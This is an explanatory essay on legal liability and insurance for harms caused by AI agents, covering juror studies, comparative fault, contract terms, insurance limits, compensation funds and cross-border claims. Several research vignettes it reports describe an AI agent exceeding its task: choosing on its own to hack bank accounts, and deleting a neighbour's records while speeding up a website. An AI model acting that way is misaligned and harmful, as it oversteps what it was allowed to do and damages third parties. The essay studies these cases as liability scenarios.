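Jurors decide each party's percentage share of responsibility by weighing how careless it was and how much its conduct contributed to the harm, with no formula to follow. An AI agent makes this harder because it looks like an actor in its own right. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people judge causes in a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. British and American participants each read one version of the story and rated how far each party had caused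 the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

The versions differed in how much the AI system decided for itself. In the low-agency version, a user told it to make money by breaking into the bank. In the medium-agency version, he only told it to "generate money quickly", and it chose hacking. In the high-agency version, he mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the system chose both the goal and the method. Just over 50 people read each of these versions, and about 80 others read each of two versions that also described the developer.

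| Version of the story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency | 82 | 62 | not mentioned |
| Medium agency | 51 | 80 | not mentioned |
| High agency | 48 | 78 | not mentioned |
| Low agency, with developer | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Medium agency, with developer | 38 | 73 | 82 |

Participants saw the user as the main cause when he had ordered the crime, and the AI system as the main cause when it had chosen the crime itself. Letting the system choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Participants judged humans more harshly for doing the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in the medium-agency story, so that a man chose to hack the bank after an AI system told him to make money, participants rated him at about 92 and the system at about 27.

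In the medium-agency story, the developer had skipped adequate security tests. Mentioning this lowered the user's rating from 51 to 38, even though the new version also said the user had gone shopping and left the system unsupervised. The AI system's rating did not change significantly. Describing the system as two components, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out, lowered the user's rating further, to 25. A utility in court would therefore have good reason to tell the jury a great deal about the developer and the agent's inner workings.

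Participants rated causation rather than carelessness and could give every party 100, so their ratings are not shares of fault and cannot be converted into percentages of an award. The results suggest which way a jury might lean, although participants had no judge's instructions.

### Where the blame goes when the AI cannot bear it

A court has to convert jurors' judgments into shares of blame that add up to 100%, and it cannot assign any share to the AI system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how jurors assign the blame that cannot go to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, each of whom judged two of four invented cases in which someone had lost $100,000. In one case, a restaurant owner asked an AI agent to speed up his website, and the agent deleted his neighbour's business records from their shared server.

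Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that developed and deployed the system, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Before a third round, they taught participants some of the apportionment rules. A calculator then showed the dollar amounts for each division.

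Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) had found that assigning fault to an AI system depends mostly on whether a person thinks a machine can be blamed. Participants in that study also blamed both developers and users heavily.

Participants often assigned more fault to the victim or the user when they could no longer blame the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues put the frequency of this shift at either 73% or 27%, depending on the comparison. The 73% figure (71 of 97 verdicts) assumes that a company should answer for everything its system does, and so should take on the AI system's share of the fault. For example, one participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. By that standard,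 the company's share should then rise to 55%, while the victim's and user's shares should stay the same.

But someone who drops the AI system and scales up the other shares in proportion would assign about 12% to the victim, 47% to the company and 41% to the user. The 73% figure counts this as a shift, although the person still weighs the three the same relative to one another. Compared with these scaled-up shares, the victim or the user gained at the company's expense in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. The 27% figure is better evidence that jurors become harsher towards victims and users, but the 73% figure matters if the law is meant to make companies answer fully for their systems.

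In the storm case, this could affect how much the victims receive. Imagine that jurors privately think the agent deserves 20% of the blame, the utility 40%, the integrator 24% and the developer 16%. If they scale up the last three shares to total 100%, they get the 50%, 30% and 20% division used above, and under several liability the victims receive $1.2bn. If they instead assign all of the agent's blame to the developer, the developer's share rises to 36% and the victims receive $1.68bn. Under joint and several liability, the victims receive $3bn either way.

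If courts treated AI agents like employees, jurors would not have to make this choice. A company that is liable for an employee's tort takes on the employee's full share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to her employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total exceeded the state's 60% threshold, making the employer jointly liable for the full award.

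### Do jurors bend the percentages to help victims?

Jurors who know that a victim with 50% of the fault gets nothing might assign the victim 49% instead. In the third round, participants who had learned a rule with such a cut-off were 3.9 percentage points more likely to end on the side that favoured the victim than those who had learned only rules without one (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a cut-off after participants learned about it, nine of them in the victim's favour.

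The people who did cross a threshold tended not to mention the money. One cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% but kept the same explanation. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it jointly liable, after assuming that the company had promised to keep data safe, which nothing in the story suggested.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault against innocent companies to make them pay. The rule would protect victims when blame shifts from a company to a user with little money. It would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 verdicts by the broader measure, because victims still could not recover their own share of the damages.

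The experiment offers only modest support for the prediction about jurors. Participants had university degrees, worked alone, read a paragraph about each case, and heard no lawyers or grieving families. Nobody told them which defendants could pay. Many started far from a cut-off, so they had little reason to cross one. Best and Donohue's (2012) study of real verdicts found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault in states where this would bar the claim, although the states may have differed in other ways. Jurors would also be much less tempted to bend a finding to secure $100,000 for a shopkeeper than to secure $1.8bn for thousands of families.

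### What contracts can and cannot shift

Companies often decide in advance, by contract, who will bear a loss. Reworked reports that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of its outputs, excludes liability for indirect losses, and typically caps damages at the previous 12 months' fees. Contracts for AI agents in Britain usually place the risk of bad outputs on the customer, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*. In the United States, Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

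Some banks have done the same with agents they did not supply. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's online terms have treated an outside AI agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds its authority (Realtid's *Bankerna* reports similar changes at JPMorgan Chase and Citi). These terms apply only as far as the law allows. Federal law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers, and banks cannot remove that protection by contract. It is less clear whether a payment is unauthorised if the customer gave the agent access but never wanted the payment.

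Such terms can be very effective between companies. If the utility in the storm case pays the integrator $20m a year, and liability is capped at a year's fees, as is typical, the utility could recover at most $20m from the integrator, however much it had paid the victims. An indemnity is even stronger, because one party promises to cover the other's liability. A utility that had indemnified the developer would have to reimburse whatever the developer paid the victims. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms, especially after gross negligence, but they generally hold large companies to their contracts.

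A family whose pipes burst has no contract with the developer, but the developer's duty of care does not depend on one. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a car manufacturer over a defective wheel, although his contract was with the dealer who sold him the car. The developer therefore cannot use terms that the utility signed as a defense against the family. It can only pay the family and then try to recover the money from the utility.

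The utility's own customers are in a weaker position because they have a contract. American utilities often use their terms of service to limit their liability for outages, sometimes to cases of gross negligence. Neighbours and guests have not agreed to those terms, but some courts apply them to other users of the supply too. Even when a customer has agreed to the terms, British businesses cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and under the EU's new product rules no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

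A contract can still reduce what people outside it collect. Suppose that under several liability the developer pays its $0.6bn and then claims the same amount from the bankrupt utility under an indemnity. The victims' claim against the utility is $1.5bn, so if the utility's $0.5bn were divided in proportion to the two claims, the developer would take about $143m that would otherwise have gone to victims. Bankruptcy law may put the developer's claim behind theirs, but the victims would have to argue for that.

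### What legislatures have chosen

Colorado's AI law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the rule applies to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. The act replaced the state's earlier AI Act in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

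For example, if an employer used biased software to reject an applicant because of her ethnicity, a court would compare the employer's fault with that of the company that made the software. If courts read the rule as imposing several liability, the applicant would bear the share of either company that could not pay. The rule would not apply to the storm case, since the victims' claims concern physical harm, not discrimination.

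The EU made the opposite choice in its new product liability directive, under which a victim can claim full compensation from any one of several companies liable for the same damage. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would expose both the companies that build agents and those that run them to civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something, according to Dickinson Wright.

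### One liable party or several?

A legislature could avoid dividing fault by making one party liable for everything, as nuclear law does with plant operators. Victims would know whom to sue, and they could be paid without anyone first comparing how the developer trained the model with how the integrator designed the product. That comparison is expensive for AI because it requires logs and test results from every company involved, and each has reason to blame the others.

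The difficulty is choosing which party to hold liable. If only the utility were liable in the storm case, the victims would receive $0.5bn. If only the developer were liable, they would receive $3bn, but the company that set the agent's permissions would pay nothing for setting them badly. The developer could respond by writing limits on permissions into its contracts and charging careless customers more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a developer and a deployer, as companies, can agree on how to share the risk. This is realistic for a few large utilities, but much less so for a developer that has thousands of small customers whose systems it cannot inspect, or one that has published its model and has no contract with the people who run it.

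Sharing liability gives every company some reason to be careful, but several liability can make that reason too weak. In the earlier negligence example, a check on the agent cost the developer $2m a year and cut the annual chance of a $3bn disaster from 0.3% to 0.1%. Assume the developer owes nothing if it adds the check and bears 20% of the fault if it doesn't. Under several liability, omitting the check costs it 0.3% × $0.6bn = $1.8m a year in expected damages. This is less than the cost of the check, so the developer omits it, even though it would prevent $6m a year of expected harm. Under joint and several liability, if the other companies can't pay their full shares, omitting the check costs the developer 0.3% × $2.4bn = $7.2m a year, so it adds the check. The utility's incentive is the same under both rules because it loses its entire $0.5bn either way.

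Joint and several liability therefore has the better case where some parties are likely to be insolvent. A developer can refuse to supply a utility that lacks adequate insurance, but a household can't choose which companies run its grid. However, a developer may then stop serving small customers, or may have to pay $2.4bn for a failure that was mostly someone else's. A partner's mistake could ruin a smaller developer, a risk that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge and consider worth taking.

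Britain has combined the two approaches for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim therefore deals with only one party. This works because British law requires motor vehicles to be insured. There is no such general requirement for companies that run AI agents.

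## Paying when losses exceed what the liable parties own

Joint and several liability lets victims collect from whichever liable company has money, but it does not help when none has enough. A developer worth $50bn could pay the $3bn award in the storm case on its own. If its model caused a $500bn disaster, the developer could pay at most a tenth of the damages. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award.

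### Why insolvency weakens deterrence

Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so the threat of damages stops growing once a loss would bankrupt the company. Suppose a precaution costs the developer $200m a year and cuts the annual chance of the $500bn disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents 0.1% × $500bn = $500m of expected harm a year, well above its cost. But the developer can lose at most $50bn, so under strict liability the precaution saves it only 0.1% × $50bn = $50m a year. Under negligence, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing, but that would save it only 0.2% × $50bn = $100m a year. Under either rule, the developer does better financially without the precaution.

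The incentive to limit the size of a disaster is weaker still. An emergency shutdown that reduced the damage from $500bn to $250bn would be worth nothing to the shareholders, because they would lose their whole investment either way.

The number of AI companies that are judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a $20bn liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb it but that most start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic, which then had annualised revenue of about $2bn, was a possible exception because it might have been able to raise more money.

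Anthropic has since grown much larger. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2bn for the first nine months of 2026 and a planned share sale that would value the company at up to $1.02tn. A $20bn liability would probably not bankrupt a company of that size.

But victims cannot collect a stock-market valuation. Much of it reflects future profits that investors expect, and a catastrophe could destroy those expectations within days. Anthropic also has $900.9bn in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If a developer went bankrupt, suppliers whose contracts were broken could compete with the victims for its remaining assets. For example, if it had $50bn in assets and owed $500bn to victims and $100bn to suppliers whose claims ranked equally, the victims would receive about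 $42bn.

### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

A company can run out of money long before it faces a catastrophe. Character Technologies settled with Megan Garcia and other families early in 2026. On 12 October that year, it announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganise or sell its business under court supervision. According to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale* (2026), the company was once worth $2.5bn but listed assets of only $50m to $100m, and liabilities in the same range. Disney offered $20m for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

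The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so the lawsuits were only part of its explanation. Money had also left the company before the families sued. In August 2024, two months before Garcia's suit, Google hired the founders and paid a licence fee reported at about $2.7bn, much of which reportedly went to buy out the company's investors.

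The parties did not disclose the terms of the families' settlements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bankruptcy will cost the families anything. The bankruptcy will matter more to people who have not settled, because a filing normally pauses private lawsuits and those claimants must then share the remaining assets with other creditors. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have also sued, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Such suits can usually continue, but a state that wins money generally has to wait with the other creditors. Having Google as a defendant was therefore valuable to the families, and a ruling that component suppliers can be liable may be worth more to future victims than a larger award against a start-up.

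### What insurers cover now

Insurance can pay damages that a company could not pay itself. A developer facing a lawsuit might turn to several ordinary policies. General liability insurance might cover injuries or property damage caused by an AI agent built into a physical product. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance covers customers' losses from faulty services, and some cyber policies might pay if a carelessly built agent makes a data breach worse. Few of these policies mention AI, but Trout reports that brokers expect them to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, partly because courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

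Insurers are changing their policy wording to exclude AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy language for American insurers, released exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. CSIS argues that, in practice, many businesses can do only what they can insure. This is plausible for a small company whose customers demand proof of insurance, but the largest developers have kept operating with very little cover.

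Insurance cover for catastrophes was limited even before these changes. According to Trout, existing policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An infrastructure exclusion could leave the companies in the storm case without cover for the outage. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue over it.

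Some insurers sell policies designed for AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has covered models that perform worse than promised, and newer firms working with insurers at Lloyd's of London cover mistakes by chatbots and agents. Most of these policies have had limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained only about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. That amount would pay for a tenth of the physical losses in the storm case.

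OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for claims. This makes payment more certain, since managers can't spend the reserve on computing power. But it doesn't increase the company's assets, and it gives no outside insurer a reason to check how careful the company is.

In the registration statement for its share offering, Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Anthropic published the statement on 26 October 2026 and revised it in November, including in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the passage on insurance.

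Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so they have reason to mention anything that might go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that long lists are common. The statement is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic knows what cover insurers have offered it.

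### When every policyholder claims at once

Insurance works by combining many risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. For example, an insurer with 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1m to an AI failure, would expect to pay $100m a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of its total payments would be about $10m, so $130m would cover the claims in nearly every year.

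Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses run the same model, and it fails for all of them or none. The expected cost is still $100m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other. It must have access to about $10bn every year in case the model fails. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that capital at risk, the insurer has to collect $800m on top of the $100m it expects to pay. Insurance would then cost nine times the expected loss, and many customers would refuse to buy it.

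Real losses fall between these extremes, but even a slight correlation makes a large difference. For *N* customers whose losses each have a standard deviation *σ* and a correlation *ρ* with one another, the standard deviation of the total is:

*σ* × √(*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*))

With 10,000 customers, a correlation of just 0.01 between their losses raises the standard deviation of total losses from about $10m to about $100m. Adding customers does not solve the problem, because each new customer is exposed to the same risk.

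Actuaries already worry that a single failure could cause losses for many cyber insurance policyholders at once. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* cites recent near misses in which many policyholders depended on one supplier, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 hit thousands of companies on the same morning, although Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the largest American companies' losses.

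A severe event could cause losses larger than the insurance market can cover. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1tn of surplus, Trout reports, and that money also has to back their policies on hurricanes, fires and car accidents. A Lloyd's scenario published in 2023 put the worldwide economic cost of a major cyberattack at $3.5tn over five years. Insurers would not owe all of that, but the difference in scale helps explain why they limit their exposure.

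Semafor compares the present gap with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers lost heavily on risks they had little data to price. They later raised premiums, narrowed cover and built better models. AI insurance may develop the same way for ordinary mistakes. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent for catastrophes, since most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude them.

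### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for a nuclear accident

Insurers were also unwilling to cover nuclear power on their own when the industry began. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to guarantee some compensation for the public and limit what the industry could owe. It has renewed the Act several times, most recently in 2024, when it extended the Act through 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the current amounts as follows.

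1. **The operator's insurance pays first.** The operator of a large reactor must carry $500m of private liability insurance for each site. This policy covers anyone who is legally liable for the accident, including suppliers, so victims do not have to work out which company has insurance.
2. **The rest of the industry contributes.** Once claims exceed $500m, every operator in the country must pay up to about $158m for each large reactor it owns, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors in the pool, this raises about $15bn. The Commission can add a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $0.8bn, if claims and legal costs use up the pool.
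3. **Liability stops at the cap.** The industry owes no more than the total, about $16.3bn. If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, victims can receive no more than 15% of it until the court approves further payments, so that early claimants do not take everything.
4. **Congress decides about the rest.** The president must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days of the court's finding. Congress has committed itself in the Act to do what is necessary for full and prompt compensation, but a later Congress would still have to vote for the money.

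A $100bn accident would use up the industry's money quickly.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operator's insurance | $0.5bn |
| Industry pool | $15.0bn |
| Surcharge | $0.8bn |
| Congress, if it votes the money; otherwise the victims | $83.7bn |

Victims might also have to wait for the industry's share. No operator has to pay more than about $25m a year for each reactor, so the pool would collect roughly $2.3bn a year and take more than six years to fill. The Commission can ask Congress to advance the money.

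If an accident is serious enough, operators must also give up most defences based on fault. Victims then have to prove that the accident caused their losses, but not that anyone was careless. This makes claims easier to prove, but the Act is much less generous about how much victims can recover. It has never been tested by a catastrophe. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American commercial plant, cost insurers about $71m in 1979 and the following years, and the industry pool has never had to pay.

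Copying the pool for AI would concentrate the burden on far fewer companies. Five developers would have to contribute $3bn each to raise $15bn, which the largest could afford. But a catastrophe caused by one AI model might lead customers, investors or regulators to abandon similar ones, so the companies in the pool could lose much of their value just when they had to pay. A nuclear accident does not normally stop reactors elsewhere from earning money, although after Fukushima, Japanese operators far from the accident had to shut down their reactors.

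### Trout's proposal for AI catastrophes

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for "critical AI occurrences", events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or whether they affected critical infrastructure. The storm case would probably qualify under the infrastructure criterion. Ordinary AI accidents would stay under existing law.

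The developer's liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer. Trout thinks developers are usually best placed to prevent such events, especially as models become more autonomous. Exclusive liability would let insurers concentrate their capacity on one company but, like any rule with a single liable party, it would spare others who contributed to the harm. In the storm case, the utility would pay nothing for the unsafe permissions it had granted.

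Finally, Trout proposes capping the developer's liability and requiring the developer to carry insurance. He expects that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. To the objection that a cap would make developers less careful, he replies that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. If a developer could pay only $50bn, a $100bn cap with compulsory insurance would give victims twice as much as unlimited liability without insurance. He also argues that raising the cap far above about $200bn would make developers do less business rather than take more care. He offers no measurements to support this, and society may want developers to do less of a very dangerous activity.

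A cap near $200bn would also be about ten times the $20bn that Trout regards as the limit of commercial insurance for one company. To cover the rest, he suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums that reflect their risk. The premiums would work like a tax on dangerous activity, provided officials could estimate the danger.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Under Trout's plan, the definition would determine whether victims had to prove fault, whom they could sue and whether the cap applied. Every party would therefore have a reason to dispute it, and a preliminary lawsuit could delay the quick payment that strict liability is meant to provide.

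### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because people have less reason to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm overall only if companies had too little incentive to be careful before they bought insurance, and if the insurers' efforts more than make up for the moral hazard.

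A post from the Institute for Law & AI uses fire insurance to explain how the first condition can arise. A fireproof house also protects the houses next to it, but its owner gains nothing from protecting them and so spends too little on fireproofing. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire it prevents. Similarly, one AI developer's safety research may help its competitors, so each developer has reason to do too little. An insurer that covered them all would gain from sharing the research.

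Insurers are more likely to make the effort when they have a few large customers rather than thousands of small ones, and when a loss could bankrupt them. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made it worse, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the danger.

Clear, strict liability also helps. An insurer can cut its costs either by preventing accidents or by making them harder to prove. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers help customers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential. Such secrecy is much less useful under strict liability, because the case no longer depends on evidence of carelessness.

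Trout would therefore require the leading developers to insure catastrophic risks with one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. Developers could not meet this requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to watch its competitors. Trout's model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body set up after the Three Mile Island accident that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

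The nuclear example is encouraging, but frontier AI meets only some of Trout's conditions. It has a few large developers and enormous possible losses. However, he finds that insurers struggle with fast-changing technology, deliberate crime and dangers nobody has thought of, all of which matter in AI. Experts also still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe, whereas engineers inspecting a reactor can draw on decades of experience. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from wider AI insurance, although he states that it did not fund the research.

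### Who bears the loss above the cap?

Gabriel Weil objects that a liability cap leaves the public bearing the largest risks. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1tn disaster, and the law caps its liability at $200bn. The public then bears 0.1% × $800bn = $800m of expected harm a year that the developer does not have to count as a cost. The cap also removes the developer's financial reason to stop a $200bn disaster from becoming a $1tn one.

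If full insurance would cost more than a developer can earn, supporters of caps see an obstacle to useful technology. Opponents can reply that a business that cannot cover its expected harm may not be worth running. That reply is strongest if insurers price the risk accurately. But insurers may charge many times the expected loss because the losses could all occur at once, as in the example of the 10,000 businesses, so a high price does not prove that the activity does more harm than good.

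Removing the cap would not by itself enable a company worth $50bn to pay $1tn in damages. The real alternatives to a cap are a larger insurance requirement, charges that developers pay before any disaster, or Weil's plan, under which courts would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) to awards for smaller harms that a company can still afford. Trout's arrangement would improve on uninsured liability if the cap were well above what a developer owned. If legislators set the cap below that, perhaps after lobbying, the arrangement would reduce both compensation and deterrence.

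### Two kinds of compensation fund

A fund can pay for losses that neither companies nor insurers can cover alone. California created its wildfire fund in July 2019, six months after PG&E filed for bankruptcy. The state planned to raise about $21bn, half from the shareholders of its three large private electricity companies and half from the companies' customers through a charge on bills.

Victims claim against the utility whose equipment started the fire, and this fund reimburses the utility for what it pays above roughly $1bn in a year. Regulators later examine whether the utility acted prudently. If it did not, it must repay the fund, generally up to a limit that depends on the size of its network. The fund keeps the utility solvent while leaving it some reason to be careful, but victims still have to negotiate or sue.

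The Eaton Fire of January 2025 destroyed more than 9,000 buildings near Los Angeles. The fund had looked large when the state designed it, but its administrator warned that claims from this one fire could exhaust it. In September 2025 the legislature authorised another $18bn, again divided between shareholders and customers.

Congress took a different approach after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within two weeks it created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which taxpayers financed without a fixed limit. People injured at the crash sites and the families of those killed could apply without proving that anyone was at fault. In return, they gave up the right to sue the airlines. The official in charge had to decide each complete application within 120 days. By the time the original fund closed in 2004, it had paid about $7bn, and 97% of the families of those killed had joined.

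| | California wildfire fund | September 11th fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Utilities' shareholders and customers | Taxpayers |
| Who qualifies | People with a valid claim against a utility whose equipment started the fire | People injured at the sites and families of those killed |
| Proof of fault | Not needed for property damage; usually needed for injury | Not needed |
| Speed | Depends on a settlement or judgment | Decision within 120 days of a complete application |
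| Cost to a careless company | Partial repayment | None |

The September 11th fund paid families much faster than the courts could have, but it did nothing to make airlines safer. The same statute limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage. Congress made these choices after the attacks, for victims who had the whole country's sympathy, and people injured in later disasters could not count on similar treatment.

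In the storm case, a fund on the September 11th model would pay for deaths and injuries but not for burst pipes or the $5bn of lost business income. A fund on the wildfire model could cover the pipes, but only after the utility had accepted or lost the claims. A legislature could combine the two models in a fund that collects money from AI developers in advance, pays injured people at once and then recovers its payments from any company found careless. A $21bn fund of this kind could pay for the storm case several times over, but it would cover only about 4% of a $500bn disaster.

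## Claims across borders and the responsibility of states

The funds that California and Congress created pay for losses within the United States. AI companies have customers in many countries, so the victims, the developer and the developer's money may all be in different places. Suppose the storm case happens in France. A Californian company developed the model, and a British company runs the agent from London. A family in Lyon falls ill in its unheated home and wants compensation from both companies.

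### Which court can hear the case

A French court would probably hear the claim because the harm happened in France. But the companies might refuse to take part, and the family could then collect only what courts elsewhere would enforce. The EU's product rules let the family sue the developer's importer or authorised representative in Europe, but either may own very little.

The family could instead sue the developer in California. Courts there have authority over a company headquartered in the state, but under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens* they may decline a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. OpenAI is making a similar request by asking a California judge to send the Tumbler Ridge suits to British Columbia.

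Americans harmed by a foreign developer's model may be unable to sue the developer in their own state's courts. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's metal-cutting machine severed four of a New Jersey worker's fingers. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no authority over the manufacturer, which had sold its machines through an American distributor and had not aimed its business at that state. A foreign developer that publishes a model for anyone to download could argue that it did not aim its business at any state either.

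### Which law applies

EU courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the careless act took place elsewhere. For defective products, they usually apply the law of the victim's home country if the product was marketed there, unless the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen that it would be. The family could therefore probably rely on French law in a French court. American states use several tests. Many apply the law of the place of injury unless another place has a stronger connection to the case.

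One AI failure can fall under the laws of several jurisdictions. If the same model fails on power grids in France, Germany and Texas on one night, a French shop might recover lost income that a German or Texan shop could not. Jurisdiction and applicable law can be hard to settle even for a single victim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* illustrates this with the case of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, but did not, after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal.

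### Whether another country will enforce the judgment

If the family wins in France, it still has to collect from companies whose assets are in California and London. The United States has no treaty with France on enforcing civil judgments, but most American states will enforce a foreign award of damages if the foreign court had authority over the defendant and followed a fair procedure. The developer could therefore dispute the French court's authority again in California.

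Britain and the EU both belong to the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, but it may not cover the family's judgment. For injury and property damage, the convention normally applies only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. The family would argue that someone caused the harm by opening a circuit breaker in France, and the British company would argue that the act was running the agent in London. If the company won that argument, the family would have to rely on ordinary English law, which generally does not enforce a foreign judgment against a company that was not present in the foreign country and had not agreed to its courts' jurisdiction.

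A dispute over oil pollution in the Ecuadorian Amazon shows how long a cross-border claim can take. Residents sued Texaco in New York in 1993. The company argued that the case belonged in Ecuador, and the American courts eventually agreed. In 2011 an Ecuadorian court ruled against Chevron, which had bought Texaco, and the award stood at $9.5bn after appeals. Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that the claimants' lawyer had obtained the judgment through fraud and bribery, and barred him from enforcing it in the United States. Canadian courts refused to let the claimants seize the assets of Chevron's Canadian subsidiary, because it was a separate company. The finding of fraud makes the case unusual, but AI companies also keep their assets in a few countries and operate through subsidiaries.

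### When a state is answerable

If the private claim fails, the French government could take up the matter with the American or British government. But under the 2001 articles of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state is responsible for conduct on its territory only if that conduct counts as the state's own and breaches one of its international obligations.

Responsibility is simplest to assign when the AI system is the state's own. The acts of an army or ministry count as acts of the state even when officials exceed their instructions. If an intelligence agency's AI agent attacked a foreign power grid, the same reasoning suggests that the government could not avoid responsibility by showing that the agent had acted against its instructions.

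A private company's conduct counts as the state's if the state directed or controlled it. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for this in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for all their abuses, because it lacked effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. Funding an AI laboratory or buying its models would fall well short of that standard.

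A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent serious harm from its territory. The leading case concerns a privately run smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The farmers were unlikely to win a lawsuit in either country, so the American government took up their complaint, and in 1935 Canada agreed to arbitration. The agreement, which *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)* reproduces, required the tribunal to apply American as well as international law. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage since 1932, according to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law. In 1941 it ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

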